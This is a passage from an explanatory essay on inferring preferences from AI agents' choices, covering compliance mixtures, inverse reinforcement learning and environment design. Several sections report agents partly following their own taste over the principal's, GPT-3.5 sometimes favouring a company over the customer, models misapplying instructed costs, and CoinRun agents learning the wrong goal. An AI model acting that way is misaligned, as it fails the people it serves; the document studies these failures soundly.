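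When the two tastes are close, confusing compliance with alignment does little immediate harm, because the agent's own choices are nearly as good for Ines as hers. It isn't clear how often they are close. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That suggests the model's preferences are close to typical ones, but always picking the majority's favorite would also predict better than another person's choice. If 70 percent of people prefer one story, the majority choice matches a random person's choice 70 percent of the time, while another random person's choice matches it only 58 percent of the time. So we can't infer from this result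 how close the model's preferences are to any particular principal's.

### When only the agent's orders are on record

If Ines has delegated lunch from the start, there are no choices of her own to compare with the AI's. Even then, four options are generally enough to recover both her tastes and the AI's, but not to tell which are hers.

Suleymanov's second example has four meals, here called soup, curry, pizza and sushi. Ines's weights are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the agent's own are 5, 4, 2 and 1. Compliance is 3/4, and the analyst sees only the mixture.

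Ines's weight for curry is twice her weight for soup, so on any menu with both, twice her soup share minus her curry share is 0. The same calculation on the agent's orders removes Ines's part. The remainder comes from the agent's own taste and is inversely proportional to the total weight *v*(*S*) of the menu.

| Menu | Soup | Curry | 2 × soup − curry | Reciprocal | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
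| All four | 1/6 | 5/24 | 1/8 | 8 | 12 |
| Soup, curry, pizza | 17/77 | 47/154 | 3/22 | 7⅓ | 11 |
| Soup, curry, sushi | 7/32 | 23/80 | 3/20 | 6⅔ | 10 |
| Soup, curry | 7/18 | 11/18 | 1/6 | 6 | 9 |

The analyst doesn't know the last column but knows that total weights add up. The first and last menus together contain the same meals as the middle two, so the reciprocals for each pair must have the same sum. Both sums are 14 (8 + 6 and 7⅓ + 6⅔).

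The analyst also doesn't know that the multiplier is 2. If the analyst replaces it with an unknown κ, the condition on the reciprocals becomes a cubic equation, whose roots here are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. The last has no meaning. The first is Ines's weight for curry relative to soup, and 0.8 is the agent's, because the same argument works with the two tastes exchanged.

To find the false root, the analyst uses the agent's orders when only soup and curry are available to calculate the compliance that each pair of roots would imply. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies 3/4 or 1/4, depending on which root belongs to Ines. The pair 2 and 1.34 implies about 0.41 or 0.59, and the pair 0.8 and 1.34 would require a negative probability. When the analyst does the same for pizza and sushi, only 3/4 and 1/4 fit all three meals. The roots that go with 3/4 are 2, 4 and 5, which form one taste, and the remaining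 true roots form the other.

The record can't show which taste is Ines's, because exchanging *u* and *v* and replacing α with 1 − α leaves every probability the same. Ines may love sushi and have an agent that complies three times in four, or she may love soup and have an agent that complies once in four. Suleymanov calls this a *label swap* and points out that the analyst still learns how different the two tastes are. A little outside evidence can settle which taste is hers. If Ines herself chooses sushi over soup once, that favors the first reading by 5 to 1, and a second such choice makes it 25 to 1.

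Compliance of exactly 0, 1/2 or 1 needs separate treatment. At 0 or 1, only one taste appears in the orders, so they never violate IIA, and nobody can tell an agent that always obeys from one that never does. At 1/2, both ways of assigning a pair of roots imply the same compliance, so this step can't show which roots belong together, but larger menus can. With these weights and α = 1/2, the correct grouping predicts that the agent orders soup from the menu of soup, curry and pizza 30 percent of the time, while mismatching the weights for curry and pizza gives 23 percent. The choice between curry and pizza alone doesn't help, because both groupings predict an even split. More generally, *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) showed that menus of two and three options are enough to learn a mixture of two Luce rules, while pairs alone are not.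 For equal mixtures of *n* options, *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) cites a method that needs the choice probabilities from only about 6*n* such menus.

The cubic is very sensitive to sampling error. Suppose the analyst has every share right except soup's share of the full menu, which is one percentage point too low, a typical error with about 1,400 orders. The root at 2 moves to about 4.7, so curry would seem nearly five times as attractive to Ines as soup. A real record of lunches would fall far short of the exact probabilities that the theorem assumes.

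### Constant compliance and other assumptions

The formula for α assumes that compliance is the same on every menu. Suppose it is 0.5 on the full lunch menu of sushi, pizza and curry but 0.55 on the shorter menus, perhaps because the agent finds Ines's wishes easier to apply when there are fewer options. Comparing the full menu with the sushi and pizza menu then gives an α of 0.4, below both true values, while comparing it with the pizza and curry menu gives 0.61, above both. The disagreement between these estimates would refute the model, but only with enough orders to tell 0.4 from 0.61.

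Compliance has varied in practice. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) had language models choose between a product that suited a customer and one that suited the company the model represented. When the company was Shell Oil, GPT-3.5 sometimes favored the customer and sometimes the company, depending on the information it received. GPT-3.5 is now old, but any agent that takes instructions from two parties could plausibly shift in this way.

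The agent's own taste can also change. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-trained version and found that the ranking of interest groups reversed, with the base model leaning toward shareholders and the trained version toward customers and employees. If an agent's record spans such an update, it mixes at least three tastes (the principal's, and the agent's before and after the update), and fitting only two would misdescribe all three.

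An agent might also blend the two tastes within every order. Language models trained with a Kullback-Leibler penalty similarly combine the reference model's tendencies with the learned reward. If the lunch agent multiplied its own weights of 1, 2 and 3 by Ines's 3, 2 and 1, it would choose by the weights 3, 4 and 3. Its orders would then follow a single Luce rule and never violate IIA. Because they would also differ from Ines's choices, Suleymanov's method would estimate α as 0, as if the agent ignored her, even though it gave her taste as much weight as its own in every order.

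An analyst can make the opposite mistake when options resemble one another. Suppose an agent with one taste orders sushi half the time and pizza half the time. When a second, identical pizzeria opens, the agent still orders sushi half the time and splits its pizza orders between the two pizzerias. The odds of choosing sushi over the first pizzeria rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. A mixture of two tastes, one that almost always picks sushi and another that almost always picks pizza, fits these orders almost perfectly. An analyst who sees only the orders would therefore wrongly infer that the agent is half-compliant and in conflict with its principal.

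### An agent that misreads the menu

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) explains odd choices by misunderstanding rather than competing tastes. For example, someone asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, and it recommends one from a political science journal because it understands "economics" too broadly. In the paper's model, the AI has one strict preference ranking. It replaces a menu *S* with its own interpretation, *I*(*S*), and picks the option it ranks highest there. The interpretation can leave out available options and include unavailable ones.

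The only restriction is that if one menu contains another, the interpretation of the larger contains the interpretation of the smaller. This is enough to reveal some preferences. If the agent recommends pizza from a small menu, its interpretation of that menu must include pizza, and so must its interpretation of any larger menu that contains the small one. If it then recommends sushi from the larger menu, it must prefer sushi to pizza.

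Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits the model if and only if the preferences revealed in this way never form a cycle. They call this condition No Shifted Cycles, and it plays the same role as GARP does for purchases. They also prove that the agent's choices reveal nothing about its ranking beyond these comparisons and what follows from them by transitivity. In their example with three options, the recommendations satisfy the condition but reveal only that the agent ranks the first option above the second, so the third could rank anywhere.

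A case of this kind can look like perfect alignment. Suppose Ines ranks sushi first, pizza second and curry third. The agent recommends sushi whenever it is on the menu and pizza whenever sushi isn't, even when curry is the only meal available. On every menu with more than one meal, it recommends what she would pick. But the agent may never have considered curry, so curry could be its favorite. If an update taught it to notice curry, it might recommend only curry. The only sign of this risk in its past behavior is that it recommended pizza when pizza wasn't available.

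Full identification requires more. Kops and Tsakas show that if the interpretations of two menus are nested only when the menus themselves are nested, the agent's mistakes amount to consistently swapping the names of options, such as always reading "sushi" as pizza and "pizza" as sushi. Its choices from single-option menus then reveal the swaps, and its choices from larger menus reveal its ranking. Requiring only that the agent recommend something on the menu isn't enough, because it may have considered only the option it recommended, in which case its choices reveal nothing about its preferences.

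The model doesn't allow for random choice, so an analyst can't apply it directly to the lunch probabilities. Still, it is another way to explain choices that shift with the menu, and the remedy is different. An agent that misreads menus needs a better description of the options, while an agent with a competing taste may need retraining.

### What language models' decisions imply

These theories assume that an AI has at least one stable taste. Language models' decisions follow some patterns that a utility function can describe. The blog Economist Writing Every Day reports that all six models in a study by Buchanan and Foster (2026) required a higher expected return to accept more risk. But Andrews cites work in which researchers extracted money from language models through *money pumps*, series of trades in which each trade looks acceptable but the whole series loses value. An agent that mixes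 two consistent tastes could have the same weakness, since it might pay to swap sushi for curry when following its own taste and pay to swap back when following Ines's.

Estimates from economic games suggest that models' preferences differ from people's. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models asked to divide money favored equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people usually are in experiments. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu analyzed 50 sessions in which GPT-4o played 18 versions of three standard games. They estimated its dislike of being ahead of the other player at 0.67, against 0.24 for people, and its dislike of being behind at 0.18, against 0.16. But its choices barely changed when the payoffs did. A parameter meant to measure how someone trades off payoffs means little if their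 choices don't respond to payoffs, so the 0.67 may describe a habit of being nice more than a preference.

The most detailed estimates concern medical decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads about a patient and then diagnoses an illness, rules it out or defers. The researchers assume that it weighs how bad a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would each be. Decisions alone don't reveal these weights, so the researchers also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the illness is. If a model prefers diagnosing an illness to ruling it out when it estimates the chance at 30 percent, it must treat a miss as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At an estimate of 60 percent, the same decision requires a ratio of only 0.67.

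Yamin and colleagues used a Luce rule to estimate the ratios between the costs. They tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one under each set of costs, given the probability of illness. This was the supplied probability where there was one, and otherwise the probability the model stated.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, when the prompt includes its own probability |
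|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own reports do. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted and scored them on the same decisions. But the researchers had only three costs to adjust, so this advantage is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the 58 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Adding random errors averaging about 10 percent to the stated probabilities changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5 percent.

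A high score doesn't always mean that the costs are well identified. In some settings the models almost always deferred. A low enough cost of deferring would explain this whatever the other two costs are, so the decisions reveal little about how the model weighs misses against false alarms. The wording of the basic prompt may also have contributed to the deferrals. It asked whether the model could make a decision, and the researchers counted "no" as a deferral, but a model might say "no" to express uncertainty without weighing any costs.

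The method also estimates only one set of costs for each model and type of prompt. If a model sometimes followed what it took to be a doctor's priorities and sometimes its own, the method would return a single compromise between them, much as the lunch agent seemed indifferent on the full menu. *XChoice* (2026) fits one set of trade-off weights to people's decisions and another to an AI's, then compares them. This can show that the weights differ, but it can't distinguish low compliance from poor alignment, because either could produce the difference.

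Yamin and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance when they told the models which costs to use. If a model had complied fully, the costs fitted to its new decisions would have matched the instructed costs. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

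Supplying a probability of illness seemed to change how the models weighed the costs, as well as what they believed. The researchers had first assumed that it would change only the beliefs, which is an exclusion restriction. The benefits they predicted from accurate probabilities on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the benefits they observed. When they instead used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models behaved as if deferring had become more costly once the prompt included a probability. The higher correlation is partly built in, because the second prediction draws on the decisions it is meant to explain. The failure of the first prediction is still strong evidence that a prompt meant to change only a model's beliefs can also change the preferences its decisions imply.

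## Changing the tasks to separate rival preferences

When Yamin and colleagues changed a prompt, the preferences implied by the models' decisions changed too. A change of task that leaves the preference intact can settle questions that repeating the old task cannot, but only if the preferences that still fit the evidence predict different behavior in the new task. Selling out hotel B separated a traveler with *w* = 0.3 from one with *w* = 0.7, while selling out C did not. An agent can therefore work out what each remaining preference predicts under every possible change before making one, and ignore the changes for which all the predictions are the same.

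### A surcharge on hotel B

Selling out B shows only which side of 0.5 the traveler's weight is on. A surcharge can measure the weight itself. Suppose the agent adds a surcharge that lowers B's overall score by *t* points, to 8 − *t*. A traveler with *w* between 0.5 and 0.75 likes A, at 2 + 8*w*, better than C, so they switch from B to A at

*t* = 6 − 8*w*

A traveler with *w* between 0.25 and 0.5 switches to C at *t* = 8*w* − 2.

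| *w* | Surcharge at which the traveler leaves B | New hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | C |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | C |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | A |

The surcharge at which the traveler switches hotels shows how far *w* is from 0.5, and the hotel they switch to shows whether *w* is above or below 0.5. A surcharge above 2 makes everyone leave B, just as if B were sold out, while a surcharge close to 0 moves almost nobody. The agent can start above 2 to learn which of the other hotels the traveler prefers, then try 1, then 0.5 or 1.5 depending on whether the traveler switches, and keep halving the range. Six bookings narrow *w* to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

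Real surcharges are in money, which adds an unknown, the number of dollars *m* that a point of score is worth to the traveler. The traveler leaves B for A when B costs *m*(6 − 8*w*) dollars extra, and the agent can't determine both *m* and *w* from that surcharge alone. But the agent can find a second surcharge when B is sold out, because the same traveler then leaves A for C when A costs *m*(16*w* − 8) dollars extra. Twice the first surcharge plus the second equals 4*m*. So if a traveler leaves B at 4 dollars extra and A at 32, a point is worth 10 dollars to them and *w* is 0.7.

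Surcharges can also separate a preference from the tendency to keep the default, much as randomized defaults do for groups of people. Suppose the traveler keeps whatever the agent has reserved unless another hotel is more than *k* points better. If the agent reserves B, the traveler switches to A when the surcharge on B exceeds 6 − 8*w* + *k*. If it reserves A, the traveler switches to B only when the surcharge is below 6 − 8*w* − *k*. If these thresholds are 0.7 and 0.1, their midpoint, 0.4, gives *w* = 0.7, and half the gap between them gives *k* = 0.3. An agent that always reserved B and ignored the effort of switching would have estimated *w* at 0.66.

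### When two environments are enough

In tasks with many steps, one policy leaves a free number for every state, which is why the record of Lena's laptops fits both an indifferent Lena and a keen one. Cao and colleagues remove this freedom by observing the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have different effects. The formula for the reward must then give the same answer in both, for every state and action:

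σ log π₁(*a*|*s*) + *v*₁(*s*) − γ₁ × (average of *v*₁ over the next states) = σ log π₂(*a*|*s*) + *v*₂(*s*) − γ₂ × (average of *v*₂ over the next states)

With *n* states and *k* actions, this gives *nk* equations for 2*n* unknown values. Adding a constant to every reward still changes no choice, so at most 2*n* − 1 of the equations can be independent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reward is identified up to that constant exactly when 2*n* − 1 equations are independent. The number of independent equations is the *rank* of a matrix that contains only discount factors and transition probabilities. An agent that knows these can therefore check whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward before it has observed anyone.

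Lena's case meets the condition if nothing changes except her discount factor. Suppose that each January there is a one-in-three chance that her employer moves everyone to company laptops. A laptop she buys now has a two-in-three chance of being useful to her next year, which lowers her effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.6. Her log odds of keeping her laptop equal the cost of replacing it minus γ*c*, where *c* is the value of having a new laptop for a year. From her old record, we know that the cost is 1.39 + 0.9*c*. Her log odds are now 1.39 + 0.3*c*, so indifferent Lena still keeps her laptop 80 percent of the time, but keen Lena keeps hers 99 percent of the time.

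Two environments can differ and still fail the condition. Suppose that in one office, Lena orders and pays for a laptop, but it has only a one-half chance of arriving by the next January. In another office, every order arrives, but the employer also gives new laptops to half of the people who didn't order one. Ordering raises her chance of having a new laptop by one half in both offices, so her log odds of not ordering are the cost minus 0.45*c* in both. Only two of the four equations are independent, and identification takes three, so no amount of data from these two offices would reveal *c*. Adding data from an office with reliable deliveries and no gifts would reveal it, because ordering there raises her chance from 0 to 1.

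Some parts of a reward can't be identified from behavior, however many environments the agent tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. If Lena enjoys sunny Januaries, she enjoys them equally whether she keeps her laptop or replaces it, so the agent can't learn this from her choices. An agent choosing laptops for her can ignore this gap, though it matters to someone measuring her happiness.

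To act well in a new environment, an agent often needs to know only that every reward consistent with the old environments leads to the right policy in the new one. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this too, and test it on a simulated grid where wind pushes the walker. Demonstrators under four different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and more demonstrators added no information. But a reward recovered from those four led to the best policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two environments supplied 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward fully, which was enough to predict the firm's behavior in a third environment. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the two environments identified the weights exactly.

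### How many tasks it takes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how fast an experimenter could learn a person's reward by choosing the environments the person acts in. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, that the person always takes the best action, and that the experimenter sees what the person would do in every state.

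If the experimenter can make actions lead anywhere, a small number of experiments is enough to estimate the person's preferences closely. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person choose, in each state, between staying there and moving to its partner. One experiment compares all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state and another ten find the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the person a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds of all the gambles after each experiment, halving the range of possible positions for every state at once. Seven of these experiments place each state within 1/128 of its true position on the scale from worst to best. The total is 27 experiments, and doubling the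 number of states would add only two.

The gambles show how strong preferences are, which Omar's purchases could not. For a traveler with *w* = 0.7, B is worth 8, A 7.6 and C 4.4, so A is eight-ninths of the way from C to B. This traveler would give up A for a gamble between B and C only if the chance of B were above eight-ninths, or about 89 percent.

Even this experimenter cannot determine the scale's zero point, its unit, or whether the person is totally indifferent and has been choosing arbitrarily. Amin and Singh accept this limit, which they call *representational* unidentifiability, and distinguish it from *experimental* unidentifiability, which better experiments can remove.

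Most experimenters can't make actions lead anywhere they like and have to choose from a limited set of environments. For them, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. In each round, it picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of the surviving rewards, even if the person's behavior there turns out to be as uninformative as possible. Suppose the best possible strategy could guarantee to rule out a certain volume with *n* environments. The greedy method comes within 1 percent of the original volume of that guarantee after at most 4.6*n* environments. (The factor is the natural logarithm of 100.)

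One test of the method added walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points to the simulated person, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With any single maze, the largest error in the estimated values was more than 5 points on average. After 25 mazes chosen at random, it was still 0.97 points, about as large as the smaller rewards. After 25 mazes chosen greedily, it was 0.27. The greedy method needed only 16 mazes to match the accuracy of 25 random ones.

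### Designing the most revealing environment

Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste effort on differences that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the environment in which the agent's current beliefs would serve the person worst. Their method uses *regret*, the value an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true reward. Each round has four steps:

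1. Draw a sample of rewards from the agent's current beliefs.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over the sample.
3. Choose the environment where even that policy has the highest average regret.
4. Observe the person in that environment and update the beliefs by Bayes' rule.

We can work through the choice by hand for a traveler whose *w* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7.

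| Task | Agent's best booking | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | B | 0 |
| C sold out | B | 0 |
| Surcharge of 1 on B | B | 0.6 |
| B sold out | A or C | 1.6 |

With B sold out, the agent has to guess, and half the time it books a hotel worth 4.4 when the traveler could have had one worth 7.6. The method therefore chooses the environment where B is sold out. It also avoids environments where no agent could do well, because even an agent that knew the true reward would do no better there, so the regret would be close to zero.

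In one test, a simulated expert walked through a maze with three goal squares and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the program never learned about the other two. The program also failed to find all three goals in mazes with randomly placed obstacles, some of which were impossible to solve. After two demonstrations in each of three designed mazes, it had located every goal and most of the lava.

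The results were less clear in simulations with continuous movement. The researchers gave each method 50 demonstrations, then measured its performance in ten environments that the expert had never visited. In the table, 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 is the expert's.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in designed environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
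| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

For the simulated hopper and half-cheetah, learning in several environments helped a lot, but designed environments did no better than random ones. Designed environments did do better in the maze and for the swimmer. But copying the expert worked better for the swimmer than any method that learned a reward, because the same movements still worked after the researchers changed gravity and the swimmer's body. Learning a reward has an advantage over imitation only if the new environment requires different behavior.

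*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper, adds a guarantee. Its method first visits every available environment in turn, because how informative an environment is depends on the reward being learned. For example, if new laptops stayed new for good, keen Lena would keep an old one less than 1 percent of the time. The agent could tell that *c* is large, but her choices would vary too little to show clearly how large. After this warm-up, the method picks the environment that would add the most information to what it already has. The largest loss in any available environment is then guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds, however many environments there are. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the noise level is known. In experiments, the method needed up to five times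 fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

*CRED* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons. In each round, a robot selects an environment, generates two routes through it and asks a person which they prefer. The same path can cross different terrain in different environments, so changing the environment can change which parts of the person's reward the answer depends on.

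### When two goals coincide in training

The same ambiguity can arise when engineers train an agent on a correct reward. The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right required the same behavior. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, a term adopted from Rohin Shah, and compare it to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability.

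The agent could also have been running to the end of the level to reach the wall behind the coin's usual place. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions.

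Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of training levels made agents miss it much less often, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The amount of randomization needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

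A success rate can be misleading when an agent without the preference being tested would often succeed too. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in about 55 percent, and the small difference could simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Getting the coin was therefore weak evidence that the agent wanted it, just as a single pizza order is weak evidence of a preference for pizza when pizza is the person's default.

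*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may still learn the wrong goal when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, so training that gets within α of the best possible score can leave that goal in place. In two of the paper's three games, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when about 10 percent of levels distinguished the goals; in the third, 1 percent was enough.

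They also tried training methods that search for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly in exactly the levels that distinguish the goals, so these methods show it more of them. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1 percent of levels distinguished the goals. Given the best possible score for each level, the most flexible method worked at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate those scores, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. A method that only reuses earlier levels can't help if the distinguishing levels never come up.

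Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, as it was in CoinRun, where the game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin wherever it was. An agent serving a principal has no such reward. It may be able to find the task that would expose its mistake, but it still needs to see what the principal does in that task.

### Auditing what a company can learn from its agents

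Companies face a similar problem when customers delegate their choices to AI agents. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta asks whether a log of the agents' actions can show which improvement, such as soundproofing or better transport links, customers would value more.

Gupta divides customers into classes. Let *p* list the unknown share of customers in each class, and let the matrix *A* give the probability of each logged action for each class. From the log, the company can learn only the action frequencies *q* = *Ap*. Let *d* list how much more each class would gain from one improvement than from the other. The company wants to know the average of *d* over its customers. It can identify that average from the log, whatever the shares are, if and only if *d* is a weighted sum of the rows of *A*, meaning that *d* lies in the *row space* of *A*.

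Suppose half the classes in our example have *w* = 0.3 and the other half have *w* = 0.7, so there are only two kinds of customer. Everyone books B from the full list, so *A* has a single row, (1, 1), and any multiple of that row has two equal entries. We can therefore use the log to answer only questions on which both kinds of customer agree, such as how much they would gain from free breakfast. That rules out comparing soundproofing with a shuttle bus, for example, where they disagree and *d* might be (−1, 1). When B sells out, the rows become (1, 0) for C and (0, 1) for A, and we can use the log to answer any question of this kind.

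In September 2026, Gupta published an audit of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The models chose products for simulated customers with stated preferences in 4,800 requests covering travel, cloud computing and workflow software. For each model, Gupta calculated 18 intervals for the difference in value between two improvements, using three mixes of customers and two levels of detail in the log. All 36 intervals included zero, so none showed which improvement was better. Mini chose the best product 73 percent of the time and Nano 56 percent, but even for a program that always chose the best product, all 18 intervals included zero.

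This doesn't prove that the logs could never answer the question. The intervals were deliberately cautious and allowed for sampling error in both the action frequencies and *A*, which Gupta had estimated from 80 tasks per class in each product area. To separate sampling error from a failure of identification, Gupta ran simulations in which the log showed a customer's class with probability η and otherwise a random one. Any η above 0 is enough for identification. But for one mix of customers, with η = 0.1 and 5,120 logged actions, the method resolved the comparison in 98 percent of simulations when it used the exact *A* and in only 1 percent when it used an estimate from 2,560 observations per class.

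In a follow-up with 1,200 requests per model, Gupta recorded the models' reports of which quality mattered most to the customer, instead of their choices. This information was already in the models' instructions but missing from the company's logs. Both models reported it correctly every time. The reports resolved three of nine comparisons per model, while the same number of logged choices had resolved none, and the intervals were half as wide on average. A simple program that read the preferences directly from the instructions, without a language model, resolved seven of nine. Gupta chose the follow-up after seeing the first results and used simulated customers, so the counts show what is possible but not what a real company should expect.

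If a company varies the tasks, it also has to record which task each customer faced. Suppose B is sold out and the booking site lists A above C for a random half of its customers and C above A for the rest. The log records only whether a customer's agent clicked the top or bottom hotel. Quiet-loving customers get A and the others get C, so the company can work out the exact share of each kind from the clicks in either group. But if it forgets to log the order of the list and pools the groups, half of all clicks will be on the top hotel whatever the customers want, and the shares can't be recovered. Gupta also requires the variation to leave the mix of customers unchanged. That condition would fail if, for example, quiet-loving customers stopped using the site when B sold out.

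### Tasks that change the preference

The theorems about changing the environment require the reward to stay the same. If it doesn't, an agent can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the talk of company laptops makes keen Lena value a new laptop of her own twice as much, at 20 points a year instead of 10. She still loses 10.39 points when she replaces one. With a discount factor of 0.6, her log odds of keeping her laptop are 10.39 − 12, or −1.61, so she now keeps it only 17 percent of the time. An agent that assumes her reward hasn't changed will set 1.39 + 0.3*c* equal to −1.61, find that *c* is −10, and conclude that she dislikes new laptops, although she likes them more than before.

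The data can sometimes reveal such a change. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no single reward may fit both environments, in which case either the preference has changed or the assumed decision rule is wrong. For Lena, a single reward can fit only if the difference between her log odds with a new laptop and with an old one is the same under both discount factors. It is 0 under both, so the false reward passes this check.

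Another environment would expose the mistake. If the chance of a switch to company laptops rose to two in three, Lena's effective discount factor would be 0.3. The agent would expect her to keep her laptop 1 percent of the time, but she would keep it 99 percent of the time. The agent could also return to the original task at the end of the experiment. This would catch a lasting change in her taste, but not one that ends when the talk of company laptops ends.

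### Principals who respond to the test

A principal who notices the experiment may stop choosing what is best in each task. If the traveler suspects that the agent will tell the hotel what it learns, they have a reason to leave B early, to keep its price down. A traveler with *w* = 0.7 who leaves at a surcharge of 0.1 instead of 0.4 will seem to have a weight of about 0.74. The agent can remove this incentive by drawing the surcharges at random in advance, so that no answer affects a later price. But it then can't use each answer to choose the next surcharge, so it would need about 63 random surcharges between 0 and 2 to match the precision of the six-booking search.

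Other principals change their behavior to help the agent. A traveler with *w* = 0.7 might book A from the full list to show the agent how much they care about quiet. An agent that treated this as an ordinary choice would conclude that *w* was at least 0.75. The traveler could have taught the agent more accurately by showing it a choice between A and C.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher who knows the reward should pick examples. The method first selects environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then selects feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same budget, it produced lower regret in new environments than spreading the teaching evenly. The best kind of feedback depended on how much the teacher could give. With only five examples, demonstrations narrowed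 the possibilities most, because each one implies that the action shown was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons between whole sequences of actions narrowed them most, though some ambiguity remained. The method treats the teacher's examples as honest choices, so a traveler using it would pick a better list and wouldn't need to exaggerate.

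### What the experiments cost

Even when a reward is identified, estimating it can take a very long experiment. If Lena is indifferent to new laptops, estimating *c* with a standard error of 1 point takes about 139 Januaries under each discount factor. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the reward is still identified, but the same precision takes about 125,000 Januaries, because the agent has to divide a small difference in log odds by 0.01. Cao and colleagues warn that their equations give stable answers only when the environments differ enough to keep errors from growing in this way. Designing environments also takes computing time. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for continuous movement, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the number of policies the computer has to optimize.

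The principal also loses out, because the most revealing tasks often take away their favorite option. Suppose again that *w* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If the agent hides B once, the traveler gets a hotel worth 7.6 points instead of 8, a loss of 0.4. If the agent never learns which hotel comes second, it has to guess when B sells out, and the traveler loses 1.6 points on average. Hiding B once is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that B will sell out later is more than one in four. If the traveler is easy to reach, the agent can avoid both losses by waiting until B sells out and letting them choose.

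## What choices leave open and what statements add

An agent that waits until B sells out will learn which hotel its traveler ranks second. But even if it could vary every list, price and default, choices alone would not reveal everything it might need to know, so it would sometimes do better to ask.

### Beliefs and desires in the same act

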